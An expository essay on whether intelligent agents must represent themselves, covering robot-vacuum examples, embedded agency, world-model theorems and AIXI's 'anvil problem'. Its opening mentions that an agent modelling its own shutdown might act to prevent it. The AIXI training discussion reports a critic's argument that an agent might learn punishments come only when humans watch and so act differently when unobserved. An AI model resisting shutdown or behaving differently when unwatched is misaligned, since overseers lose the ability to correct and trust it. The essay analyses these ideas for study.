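# Whether intelligent agents need to represent themselves and their own continued existence

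## What does it mean for a decision procedure to refer to itself?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person. Self-reference here means that the agent's choices depend on facts about the agent, such as where it is, how long it will keep running or what it will do next. Engineers, logicians and philosophers disagree about whether an agent must represent such facts to decide well, partly because they have different facts in mind. The question also matters in practice, because an artificial agent that models its own shutdown might act to prevent it.

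A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. It may be a short list of instructions or a neural network with billions of parameters. *Reward* and *utility* are numbers that the agent's choices should maximize. Reward arrives step by step, while utility scores a whole outcome. A *world model* is anything in the agent that lets it predict the results of its actions. Every agent has a policy, but some have no world model. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees without predicting how the temperature will change.

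The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility. For an act A, with possible outcomes o, the definition is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. These outcomes happen to concern the walker's own comfort, but the theory does not require that. Someone can consistently prefer to die so that a child may live, and the formula handles this preference like any other. An agent's own existence therefore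 has no special place in the mathematics. If it matters to a decision, it has to come in through the outcomes, the utilities or the probabilities.

### One robot, four kinds of self-reference

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner follows a fixed rule: when its battery voltage drops below a threshold, it stops cleaning and drives towards the beacon on its charging dock. The rule keeps the robot running. This is *implicit dependence*, in which an agent's behaviour varies with its own continuation although nothing in the agent represents that continuation. The voltage reading carries information about the robot, but it only triggers the rule, and no part of the software computes what an empty battery would lead to. An observer could tell this from the robot's behaviour. If the voltage falls just below the threshold with half a square metre of floor left to clean, the robot still stops and drives to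 the dock, and it would do the same if somebody had unplugged the dock.

Implicit dependence doesn't even require a voltage reading. In December 1949, Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) describes each of these "tortoises" as running on a photocell, a touch contact, two motors and two thermionic valves. Elsie drove towards moderate light and turned away from strong light, which kept it out of its brightly lit charging hutch while the battery was fresh. In Walter's account, no component measured the charge, but as it fell, the amplifier weakened until strong light no longer set off the turn, and Elsie drove in and recharged. The evidence for these returns is limited. A time-exposure photograph, taken with a candle on Elsie's back, traces one path into the hutch. A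 BBC newsreel also shows a run home, but Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight line.

A more expensive robot vacuum cleaner predicts its own charge. Suppose it estimates its charge at 30 per cent and must choose between cleaning the study now and charging first. Its world model gives a 0.7 chance that the battery will last. A clean study now has utility 10, and a dirty study with the robot stranded under the desk has utility 0, so starting now has an expected utility of 7. Charging first guarantees a clean study two hours late, which has utility 8, so the robot charges. At 60 per cent charge, the chance of finishing might be 0.95, which would raise the expected utility of starting now to 9.5, and the robot would clean. The charge estimate is a *self-variable*, a quantity in the world model that tracks the agent's own condition. The utilities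 here depend only on whether and when the floor gets cleaned, and the robot's condition affects the choice only through the probabilities. A *self-model* consists of several self-variables and rules for how they change (charge falls faster on carpet, a full dust bin weakens the suction), and it can be exact or very rough.

Suppose two identical robots share a flat and receive the same live floor plan, which shows one dot in the kitchen at 80 per cent charge and another in the hall at 15 per cent. A robot could store every fact on that plan and still have no way to work out which dot its next motor command will move, or whether it is the one that needs to recharge. *Self-location* is the information that picks out one thing in the modelled world as the agent that is deciding. With only one robot on the plan, the problem is easy to miss because the engineers have already solved it by connecting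 these sensors and wheels to this processor.

Some plans depend on the robot's later choices. A large carpet takes two sessions with a charge in between, and a half-cleaned carpet is worth little. Starting on it now makes sense only if the robot will choose to return to it after recharging, rather than go to the kitchen, where fresh crumbs may by then score higher. Forecasting that choice is *self-prediction*. It differs from forecasting the battery level because the same procedure produces both the forecast and the choice, and the forecast may change the choice. An agent can also try to predict the choice it is making now, but whether it should is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a decision-maker should not assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about.

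### Self-reference without consciousness

None of these mechanisms requires consciousness. A trigger compares two numbers, a charge estimate is a value in memory, a location is a label on a map, and a program can forecast its later choices by running its own policy on imagined inputs. An engineer can build and test each one without taking a view on whether the machine has experiences.

Behaviour that looks self-aware is a poor guide to whether a machine represents itself. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes Walter's description of a robot tortoise flickering and jigging in front of its reflection in a mirror. Walter remarked that the same behaviour in an animal might pass as evidence of some degree of self-awareness. The wiring that Holland describes is enough to explain this behaviour. The tortoise's headlamp lit up only while the steering motor ran. When the photocell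 detected the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The machine was responding to itself, in a sense, but it could not tell its own lamp from any other light.

Philosophers who write about self-consciousness usually mean something much more demanding. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes the minimal self-involvement that comes with any experience from reflective self-consciousness, in which a subject takes a stand on how things are, evaluates that stand by norms of truth and value, and revises it in light of reasons. A vacuum cleaner with an excellent self-model does none of this. Acting for reasons does not seem to require it either. Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017), points out that we naturally say a dog goes to the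 kitchen because it wants food and thinks there is food there, and that this gives us no reason to think the dog has a concept of itself as the one who is going. A system can have all four kinds of self-reference without being conscious, but a system that has them may still be conscious.

### Needed for what?

Whether intelligence needs self-reference has no single answer, because an agent can need or have some of the four kinds without the others. A vacuum cleaner that runs off a mains cable doesn't need a charge estimate, and one that is alone in the flat can rely on its wiring for self-location. If it picks the dirtiest visible spot every few seconds and never plans further, it doesn't need to forecast its own choices. A robot in a dark cupboard may have a precise estimate of its charge but no estimate of its location. Showing that one kind is indispensable for some task therefore doesn't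 show that the other three are.

"Need" is also ambiguous. An agent might need self-reference to act at all, to act well over a wide range of tasks, or to survive in a hostile world. The first claim is the easiest to test, and the cheap vacuum cleaner already counts against it for any self-reference beyond implicit dependence. (A cleaner on a mains cable that bumps into walls and turns lacks even implicit dependence.) Acting well over a wide range of tasks demands more, because a robot that must work in any home, on any battery, at jobs its makers did not foresee, cannot rely on one threshold tuned for one flat. A hostile world adds a further demand, because a child who hides the dock or a rival who jams its beacon will exploit the regularities that a fixed rule depends on.

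The history of the field fits this division fairly well. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) sorts computational agents into four families. Normative agents act within obligations and prohibitions, adaptive agents learn from reward, and rational-choice agents maximise utility. Only the fourth family starts from a model of "self", and it developed largely apart from the others. Researchers therefore built three sorts of working agents without putting a self at the centre, which is decent evidence that an agent can act without one, but little evidence about the stronger needs. The self-modelling family came largely out of concern with upkeep. Autonomic computing, a term IBM coined in 2001, aimed at systems that configure and optimise themselves, diagnose and repair their own faults, and defend themselves against attack, so that their owners could do without a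 large skilled staff.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Much of the theory of rational action leaves the agent out of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about himself. He can treat himself as an indivisible, unchanging atom and simply look for the inputs that lead to the most reward. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *dualistic*, meaning that the theory places it outside its environment and connects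 the two only through observations and actions. Their main formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent.

Emmy is an *embedded agent* because she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents. Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so events in the world can alter or destroy her. These features overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is might contain copies of her, which blurs the line between her actions and theirs. It is also harder to say what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei compares the results of different inputs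 to a function, but Emmy's choice is part of the world she is modelling, and only one of her possible actions will ever happen.

The contrast does not exactly match the four kinds of self-reference. Alexei can monitor his character's health bar, and a dualistic theory can likewise represent a robot's battery. Textbook reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, treats a robot's battery, wheels and sensors as parts of the environment and only the decision-making as the agent. But nothing in the game corresponds to the processor that computes the decision. Replacing the vacuum cleaner's policy in an overnight update is like changing the player, who is not part of Alexei's game.

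Emmy faces much harder problems. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece, points out that a fully detailed model of her world would have to include a fully detailed model of her, which would be as large as she is, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head". It suggests that she may need a "bridging hypothesis" to connect what she learns by introspection to her model of the physical universe. This is a harder form of self-location than the two dots on a floor plan. To make long-term plans, she also has to model how she will act later and have some trust in the agent she will have become.

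Being embedded does not mean that an agent must represent itself. Every real machine is embedded, including Elsie, which represented nothing. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey of obstacles to a theory of good reasoning. An obstacle to defining ideal reasoning need not stop a machine that relies on responses that usually work.

Opinions differ widely on how much self-reference a capable agent needs. The essay *Does robust agency require a self?* argues that an agent does need a self in environments that disturb or oppose it, and Srinivasa and Deshmukh believe that deeper forms of intelligence will require an intricate model of self. Roelofs argues that rational agents in the right relations to one another could replace "I" with "we", and Derek Parfit allowed for rational agents with no first-person concepts at all. The least demanding view is that a good policy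 is enough, regardless of what it represents.

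## What must a capable agent represent?

Several theorems appear to show that a capable agent needs more than a good policy. They derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs, whatever its design. Most concern models of the environment. Whether they also require the agent to represent itself depends on their assumptions, especially about the goals it must achieve.

### The good regulator theorem

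In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a changing system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict. The best regulator makes this entropy as small as possible.

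Suppose a dial can show 0, 1 or 2. A regulator reads the dial and outputs one of the same numbers, and the outcome is the sum of the two, with 3 counted as 0 and 4 as 1. To hold the outcome at 0, the regulator must output 0 when the dial shows 0, 2 when it shows 1, and 1 when it shows 2. Someone who saw only the outputs could then work out every dial reading. Conant and Ashby had this kind of relation in mind. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that they required a structure-preserving map from the system to the regulator, so that the regulator behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the system.

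The proof covers less than the title claims. If two answers have the same effect on the outcome, a regulator can toss a coin between them and still regulate perfectly, although the dial reading no longer determines its answers. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as "unnecessarily complex", so they proved the claim only for some good regulators. Their sense of "model" is also very weak. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem only shows, under several strong assumptions, that an entropy-minimising regulator has a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same response to the same state. Such a policy may also give the same response to every state. If the outcome depended only on the regulator's number, a regulator that always answered 0 would be perfect. By the theorem's standard it would also be a model of the dial,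 although its answers carry no information about the dial.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which also covers machines that can sense only part of their surroundings. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines and choose a "good set" of joint states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the pair stays in the good set forever. An observer can consistently interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with its sensory input. The model depends partly on the observer's choice of interpretation, and it may be as trivial as a single belief that never changes. This explains how simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model.

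The good set can also describe the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature, but the theorem still yields a model of the environment. If Elsie, Walter's robot tortoise, had reliably kept itself charged, it would have been a good regulator of its own battery. An observer could then have credited it with beliefs about lamps and hutches, but it wouldn't follow that it had any beliefs about itself.

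### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it. In response, Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a result that would not hold for a constant policy.

Their environment has a finite number of states. For each state s and action a, the *transition probability* P_ss'(a) is the chance that the next state is s'. A world model, in their sense, is a table of estimates of these probabilities with bounded errors. The agent sees the current state in full, receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A simple goal is to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and the agent may receive a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal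 is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a faulty machine or find an engineer.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, which Richens and colleagues express as a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. An agent can still meet the bound if it always fails at goals that no policy can achieve.

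The proof recovers the table by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a delivery robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to estimate this number from the robot's policy. The experimenter tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and either see it open at most k times or see it open more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two, for example left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". When k is 6, the door opens more than 6 times with probability about 0.65, so a perfect agent goes right. When k is 7, the door opens at most 7 times with probability about 0.62, so the agent goes left. The experimenter raises k from 0 to 10, finds that the policy switches to left at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers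 the whole table from the agent's first moves alone.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where p is the true transition probability and the hat marks the estimate. Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt consists of returning and observing the result, and the committing move adds one more step. With δ = 0.2, the error for the door is at most 0.16 at depth 21 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Depth can also make up for poor performance. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.15 at depth 201.

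The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability. An agent could satisfy the regret bound while treating such an event as impossible. This matters for self-representation because an agent's own breakdown may be this rare.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern only the next state, do not need the table. They have to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. If pushing a door opens it more often than knocking does, a robot should push, whether pushing works seven times in ten or nine. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about any individual transition probability. Its policy may still carry some information about its world. For an agent that maximises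 a single reward function, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount at n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full table has 2,000 entries.

Richens and colleagues also ran their method on a randomly generated environment of that size. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour, then tried to recover the transition table from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell with the square root of the depth the agent could handle. This suggests that the result can hold even when its assumptions partly fail, at least in a tiny environment where the agent sees everything.

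The theorem Richens and colleagues prove does not settle whether such an agent *represents* its world. They say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table with the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem without computing any predictions. No real machine could store that table for an interesting environment, so a capable agent probably has to compress it into something that does predict. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but it is not part of the proof.

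### When the goals require a self-variable

Real agents often have a partial view of their surroundings and choose some of their actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although the estimates are less accurate. A partial view limits what anyone can recover from an agent's choices. For example, if all states look alike to the agent, its choices cannot reveal the probabilities of moving between them.

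Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumption about competence. The agent no longer has to do well at every goal, only on average over a distribution of tasks. Each task is a bet on whether a certain result will follow from a certain course of action. If the result has probability p, the margin of the bet is m = |p − 1/2|. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w has a regret of

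$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

so mistakes on near coin-flips cost little and mistakes on clear cases cost a lot. From this, Nayebi derives a theorem about memory. If two histories look the same at the moment of decision but call for opposite confident bets, an agent with low regret cannot have the same internal state after both.

A delivery robot without a battery gauge shows how this can require a self-variable. A full charge lasts for two legs, each a drive from one stop to the next. On some mornings the robot has charged overnight, and on others it has already made an early delivery and has one leg left. The depot looks the same to its camera either way. Before each trip, the robot must report whether it will complete the trip alone. If it reports that it won't, the firm sends a van to follow it. Stranding a parcel with no van counts as a failure, and so does sending an unnecessary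 van.

Suppose first that the firm only sets one-leg trips. The robot completes them with probability 0.99 on both kinds of morning, so it should always report yes. It does just as well if it ignores what happened earlier, so no theorem about performance can show that it tracks its battery.

Two-leg trips are different. The robot completes them with probability 0.9 after a night on the charger and 0.1 after an early delivery. If both kinds of morning are equally common and the robot treats them alike, its reports will be right half the time, however it randomises. A robot that remembers the early delivery can be right 90 per cent of the time. The forgetful robot's average regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Nayebi's theorem gives the same figure:

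$$\bar{\delta} \ge \frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Here q is the probability that the evaluation picks two histories that the agent's memory merges and a bet for which the correct answers are opposite in the two histories, with a margin of at least γ. In the example, q is 1 and γ is 0.4. Any robot with a lower average regret must have some internal state that differs between the two mornings. This is about the smallest possible self-variable, a single bit that records whether the robot has driven since its last charge.

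More varied trips require a finer distinction. Suppose a bigger battery lasts for five legs and the firm sets trips of one to five legs. A robot with enough charge for two legs and a robot with enough for three should make opposite bets on a three-leg trip. Any other two charge levels also call for opposite bets on some trip, so the robot's memory has to distinguish every level, which amounts to a rough estimate of its charge.

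The robot and its battery can be the same in both cases, so whether the robot needs the self-variable depends on the firm's choice of trips. Nayebi gives the general caveat that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. How often the goals test those states also matters. If only one trip in ten has two legs, q falls to 0.1 and the bound to about 0.04, so a robot with an average regret of 0.05 could ignore its battery. A fault that matters on one trip in ten thousand would place almost no requirement on what the robot represents.

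The theorem also isn't specific to the robot's own battery. If the parcels travelled on a separate motorised trolley, the same bets would require the same memory about the trolley. If the robot could see a gauge, it would need no memory, because it could report no whenever the needle was low, which is another case of implicit dependence. The reports also don't show that the robot stores the figure 0.9, since simple bets reveal only which result is more likely. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering lotteries with known odds.

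Another of Nayebi's results concerns "regimes", lasting conditions that reverse the right answer to the same question. If a worn battery or a damaged wheel reverses the right answer often enough, the agent must keep track of that condition across tasks. Robots that learn models of their own bodies do this in practice. Nayebi compares the variables that track regimes to the emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour as a whole, but does not claim that an agent with them would feel anything.

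### A world model need not be a self-model

A good world model can predict the results of an agent's actions without predicting which actions the agent will take, because a transition probability takes the action as given. For example, a robot can accurately estimate what will happen if it turns left without predicting whether it will turn left. An agent's ability to predict the results of its own actions therefore does not show that its world model includes the agent.

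Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this distinction precise. A model of the environment predicts future observations from future actions, while a model of the agent predicts future actions from future observations. A joint model predicts the combined stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce. For each kind of model, they group all histories that lead to the same predictions, which gives the smallest set of internal states needed to make those predictions. These groupings generally differ, so a state that is enough to predict observations may not be enough to predict the agent's own actions.

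In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each action. Predicting the readings under every possible course of action takes infinitely many states, because the agent could leave the bit unchanged indefinitely, and each new reading would add evidence about it. But a simple agent might have only three memory states and always reset the bit after leaving it unchanged once or twice. Those three states are enough to predict its actions. The combined stream of actions and readings is also easy to model, because this agent never leaves the bit unchanged more than twice in a row.

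The example shows how much a model of the environment can differ from a model of the agent. It also suggests how a learned model might depend on the agent without representing it. A compact model trained on the agent's experience may be accurate only for the situations that the agent's usual behaviour produces. The agent's policy has then shaped the model, but no separate part of the model represents the policy, and the model's predictions may fail if the policy changes. The transition table in the theorem of Richens and colleagues is a model of the environment, and predicting one's own actions is a separate problem.

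### Bennett's three orders of self

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026, AAAI Symposium Series) defines three orders of self and offers a proof that each is necessary for a certain ability. The paper is part of Bennett's Stack Theory, in which a learner should adopt the *weakest* rule that fits its experience, meaning the one that remains compatible with the largest number of further possibilities. The proofs concern behaviour, and Bennett relies on earlier work to associate the three orders with human-like consciousness.

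A first-order self separates what the agent did from what it only observed. Formally, it is the weakest statement that holds in every episode the agent caused and in none that it only watched. Suppose a robot has two records of a door swinging open, identical except that the robot pushed the door in one and the wind opened it in the other. Bennett proves that if the robot can do better by treating such episodes differently, its internal state must contain a tag that distinguishes them. This follows almost immediately from the premise, much as the delivery robot's memory followed from the two-leg trips. The tag is useful because an agent that confuses its own effects with coincidences will learn the wrong lessons about its actions. But the tag may be a single bit, and it counts as a self only under Bennett's definition.

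The second-order self is the agent's representation of how an audience represents the agent. Bennett's proof uses a game in which a speaker must transmit a 0 or a 1. The listener either takes messages literally or inverts them, with equal probability, and the speaker may send one test message and observe the response. A speaker that ignores the response succeeds at most half the time, while one that uses it can always succeed. Bennett concludes that the speaker needs a second-order self. The arithmetic is right, but a very short program can win the game by sending a 1 and inverting the real message if the listener decodes the 1 as a 0. The program stores one fact about the listener and nothing about the listener's view of the speaker. The conclusion therefore depends on the further premise that using the response amounts to having a second-order self.

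A third-order self adds another round of this nesting, and Bennett connects it with commitment. In his trust game, a player can give up c of its payoff to remove its option of exploiting a partner before the partner decides whether to trust it. If the player can't bind itself like this, rational players end up without trust. If it can, and c is less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which the player binds itself and the partner trusts it, with payoffs of 1 − c for the player and 1 for the partner. This explains why binding is valuable, but the claim that it requires a third-order self is again a separate premise. An escrow program that locks up a deposit is a counterexample unless "third-order self" is defined very broadly.

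Bennett adds three simulations, each run over many randomly generated small worlds. One compares a learner that picks the weakest rule with a learner that picks the shortest. The two disagreed on about 31 per cent of tasks. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, the weakest rule had no regret and the shortest lost about 13 bits on average, a factor of roughly 8,000 in odds. The zero regret was expected because Bennett had already proved the weakest rule optimal under that assumption. The weakest rule also did much better when the constraints had unequal probabilities (0.2 bits against 7.3). These results support choosing the weakest rule when learning, but they do not bear on whether learners need selves.

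The other simulations are closer to the theorems. A speaker facing an unfamiliar listener got its message across 93 per cent of the time after two well-chosen test messages, compared with 18 per cent if it assumed the listener was like the one it had trained with. In the trust game, binding produced trust in 44 per cent of worlds over the shortest horizon and 95 per cent over a horizon five times as long, while promises without binding produced none. But in a variant where some systems keep their promises and others sometimes lie, promises alone produced trust in 63 per cent of cases over the shortest horizon, so binding is necessary only if promises carry no information about who makes them. Bennett specified the competing strategies himself and did not compare agents that have a self-model with agents that lack one, so the results show that testing an audience and making commitments help,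 but not that an agent needs a self.

Nayebi, who considers Bennett's wider framework, notes that it relies on additional assumptions about exchangeability, representation and incentives, which the regret theorems do without.

### Agents that must maintain themselves

The essay on robust agency bases its argument on *autopoiesis*, or self-production, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell, for example, makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it a cell. The essay combines this idea with Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind as a collection of simpler agents that compete with one another, and treats the self as whatever arrangement keeps them coordinated efficiently. Ronald Coase explained firms similarly, as a way to avoid the expense of negotiating a separate contract for every task. The essay argues that a machine that goes on learning for years would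 need something comparable, because its changes have to remain consistent with one another.

The argument from autopoiesis needs three premises: the environment wears the agent down, nobody else repairs it, and agents that fail to maintain themselves disappear. If all three hold, the surviving agents will be good at maintaining themselves. But maintenance doesn't require representation. A bacterium corrects its ion concentrations by negative feedback without any internal description of a bacterium, so the argument supports only implicit dependence. The second premise also fails for most software, since engineers back it up, patch it and restart it. The paper answers the objection that programs are only tools by saying that engineers have much less control over learned systems than they like to think. That may be true, but poor control over a system's behaviour doesn't make the system responsible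 for its own upkeep. The paper accepts that a narrow system such as the Go program AlphaGo may manage without a self, and describes the argument as speculative.

The essay also argues that an agent gains by knowing what others expect it to do, because predators, traders and game players all try to predict one another. This requires some representation of oneself as others see it, but only if the agent has to outguess its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, without modeling anyone. Against a predictable opponent, a player with a good model of what that opponent expects would do better. Competition alone therefore doesn't require a self-model, although having one often helps an agent beat predictable opponents.

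A more convincing claim is that an agent that has to decide whether to act now or calculate for longer needs some idea of how fast it calculates, which is a fact about itself. How much this matters also depends on the tasks. If every deadline is ten seconds away, a fixed cut-off will do, but if deadlines vary from a second to a day, an agent will do better if it can estimate how much it will get done.

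The biological argument at least concerns agents that can perish, which Richens and colleagues exclude. They assume that the robot can reach every state from every other, because it has to return to the door for each attempt. A robot that can break down for good violates this assumption, so their theorem doesn't show that it must model its own end. Cifuentes makes the same assumption, but Nayebi's theorem about memory does not need it, because the delivery firm can score a report on whether the robot will return even if it never does. If the firm tests this often enough, a robot with low regret must distinguish the histories that lead to permanent breakdown from those that do not. But these tests give the robot no reason to avoid breaking down, because a correct report that it will not return counts as a success.

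## How can an agent that leaves itself out of its model respond to its own end?

Unlike the delivery firm's tests, reward can give an agent a reason to avoid breaking down, because an agent rewarded at each step receives nothing after it stops working. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the clearest case for studying whether this works without a self-model. It can learn any computable regularity in its environment, but the theory leaves AIXI itself out of that environment.

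### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and produce percepts, and together they cover every computable environment. A hypothesis ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. Suppose a lever has paid out on each of its first fifty pulls. "The lever always pays" might take 20 bits to describe, and "the lever pays until the hundredth pull and never again" might take 30. Both fit the record, but the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. AIXI predicts with the weighted sum of all its hypotheses,

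$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

where e stands for the percepts up to time t and a for the actions. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ, usually with a discount on later rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no algorithm can find K(ν) for every ν.

The double bar in the formula separates what AIXI predicts from what it takes as given. AIXI assigns probabilities to its percepts but none to its own actions, which enter every hypothesis as input from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist because it treats its policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. When it plans, it assumes that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Nor can AIXI appear in any of its own hypotheses, since they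 are all computable and AIXI is not. (Variants such as Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, drop some of these assumptions.)

AIXI can still have self-variables. A hypothesis can describe the robot that carries AIXI's camera, including its battery and processor. Nate Soares, then at MIRI, questioned how much of itself AIXI can model this way, using a game in which a box of prizes destroys its contents if it detects too much heat from the agent's computing. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware would learn from experience that some of them produce heat. But no hypothesis can make AIXI's future choices depend on the processor. A hypothesis may predict a dark screen if the processor breaks, yet AIXI still plans as though it will go on choosing actions.

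*Anvil Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as concluding that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". The danger comes from exploration. Suppose AIXI sees a 1 per cent chance that dropping the anvil opens up a source of reward worth 1,000, and otherwise expects to waste a moment worth 1. Its expected gain from dropping the anvil is then 10 − 0.99, or about 9. An agent that otherwise expected to lose 500 units of future reward would expect a gain of 10 − 495, or −485, and would not drop the anvil.

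*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a defender of AIXI and a critic, considers what AIXI might expect instead of death. If it has learned that its camera lens gets dirty, it might expect to see more clearly once the camera is gone. It might also expect to lift heavier objects without a clumsy body in the way. The critic adds that people learn about death by watching others die and seeing themselves as the same kind of creature. AIXI can watch a robot die, but it has no general reason to think of itself as another robot.

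The objection is weaker than it appears because it conflates two problems. One is that any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake before it has the relevant experience. Even a toddler with a good concept of itself may walk off a ledge. The other is dualism, which doesn't make an agent reckless by itself. People who believed in immaterial souls generally still avoided physical danger, and a hypothesis that treats the camera as a physical object will predict a dark picture after the anvil lands, without needing extra bits to do so. Dualism does remove the guarantee that AIXI will draw the right conclusion about its own choices, but Yudkowsky's argument does not prove that AIXI will fail to draw it.

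### Can training replace a self-model?

The defender in the dialogue suggests punishing AIXI a little whenever it approaches a cliff or lifts the anvil. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so after eight dangers that hurt more as it gets closer, it should predict that a ninth will too. The critic raises three difficulties. AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may leave out exotic threats. Small punishments also would not outweigh a large reward that AIXI predicts might be at the bottom of the cliff, because the expected punishment would have to be roughly as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. And AIXI would learn that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, so it might try the cliff when nobody is watching.

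The defender also proposes tampering with AIXI's hardware in ways that do no lasting harm, so that it can learn how the hardware affects its behaviour. Wyeth uses the example of a robot that cleans up nuclear disaster sites to show why this fails for ordinary AIXI. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its decisions without predicting them, so it would keep entering these rooms with a plan to behave properly. Its record of past misbehaviour would look like the record of a game played by a bad player, which could teach it about the game but not about what happens to its own choices in those rooms.

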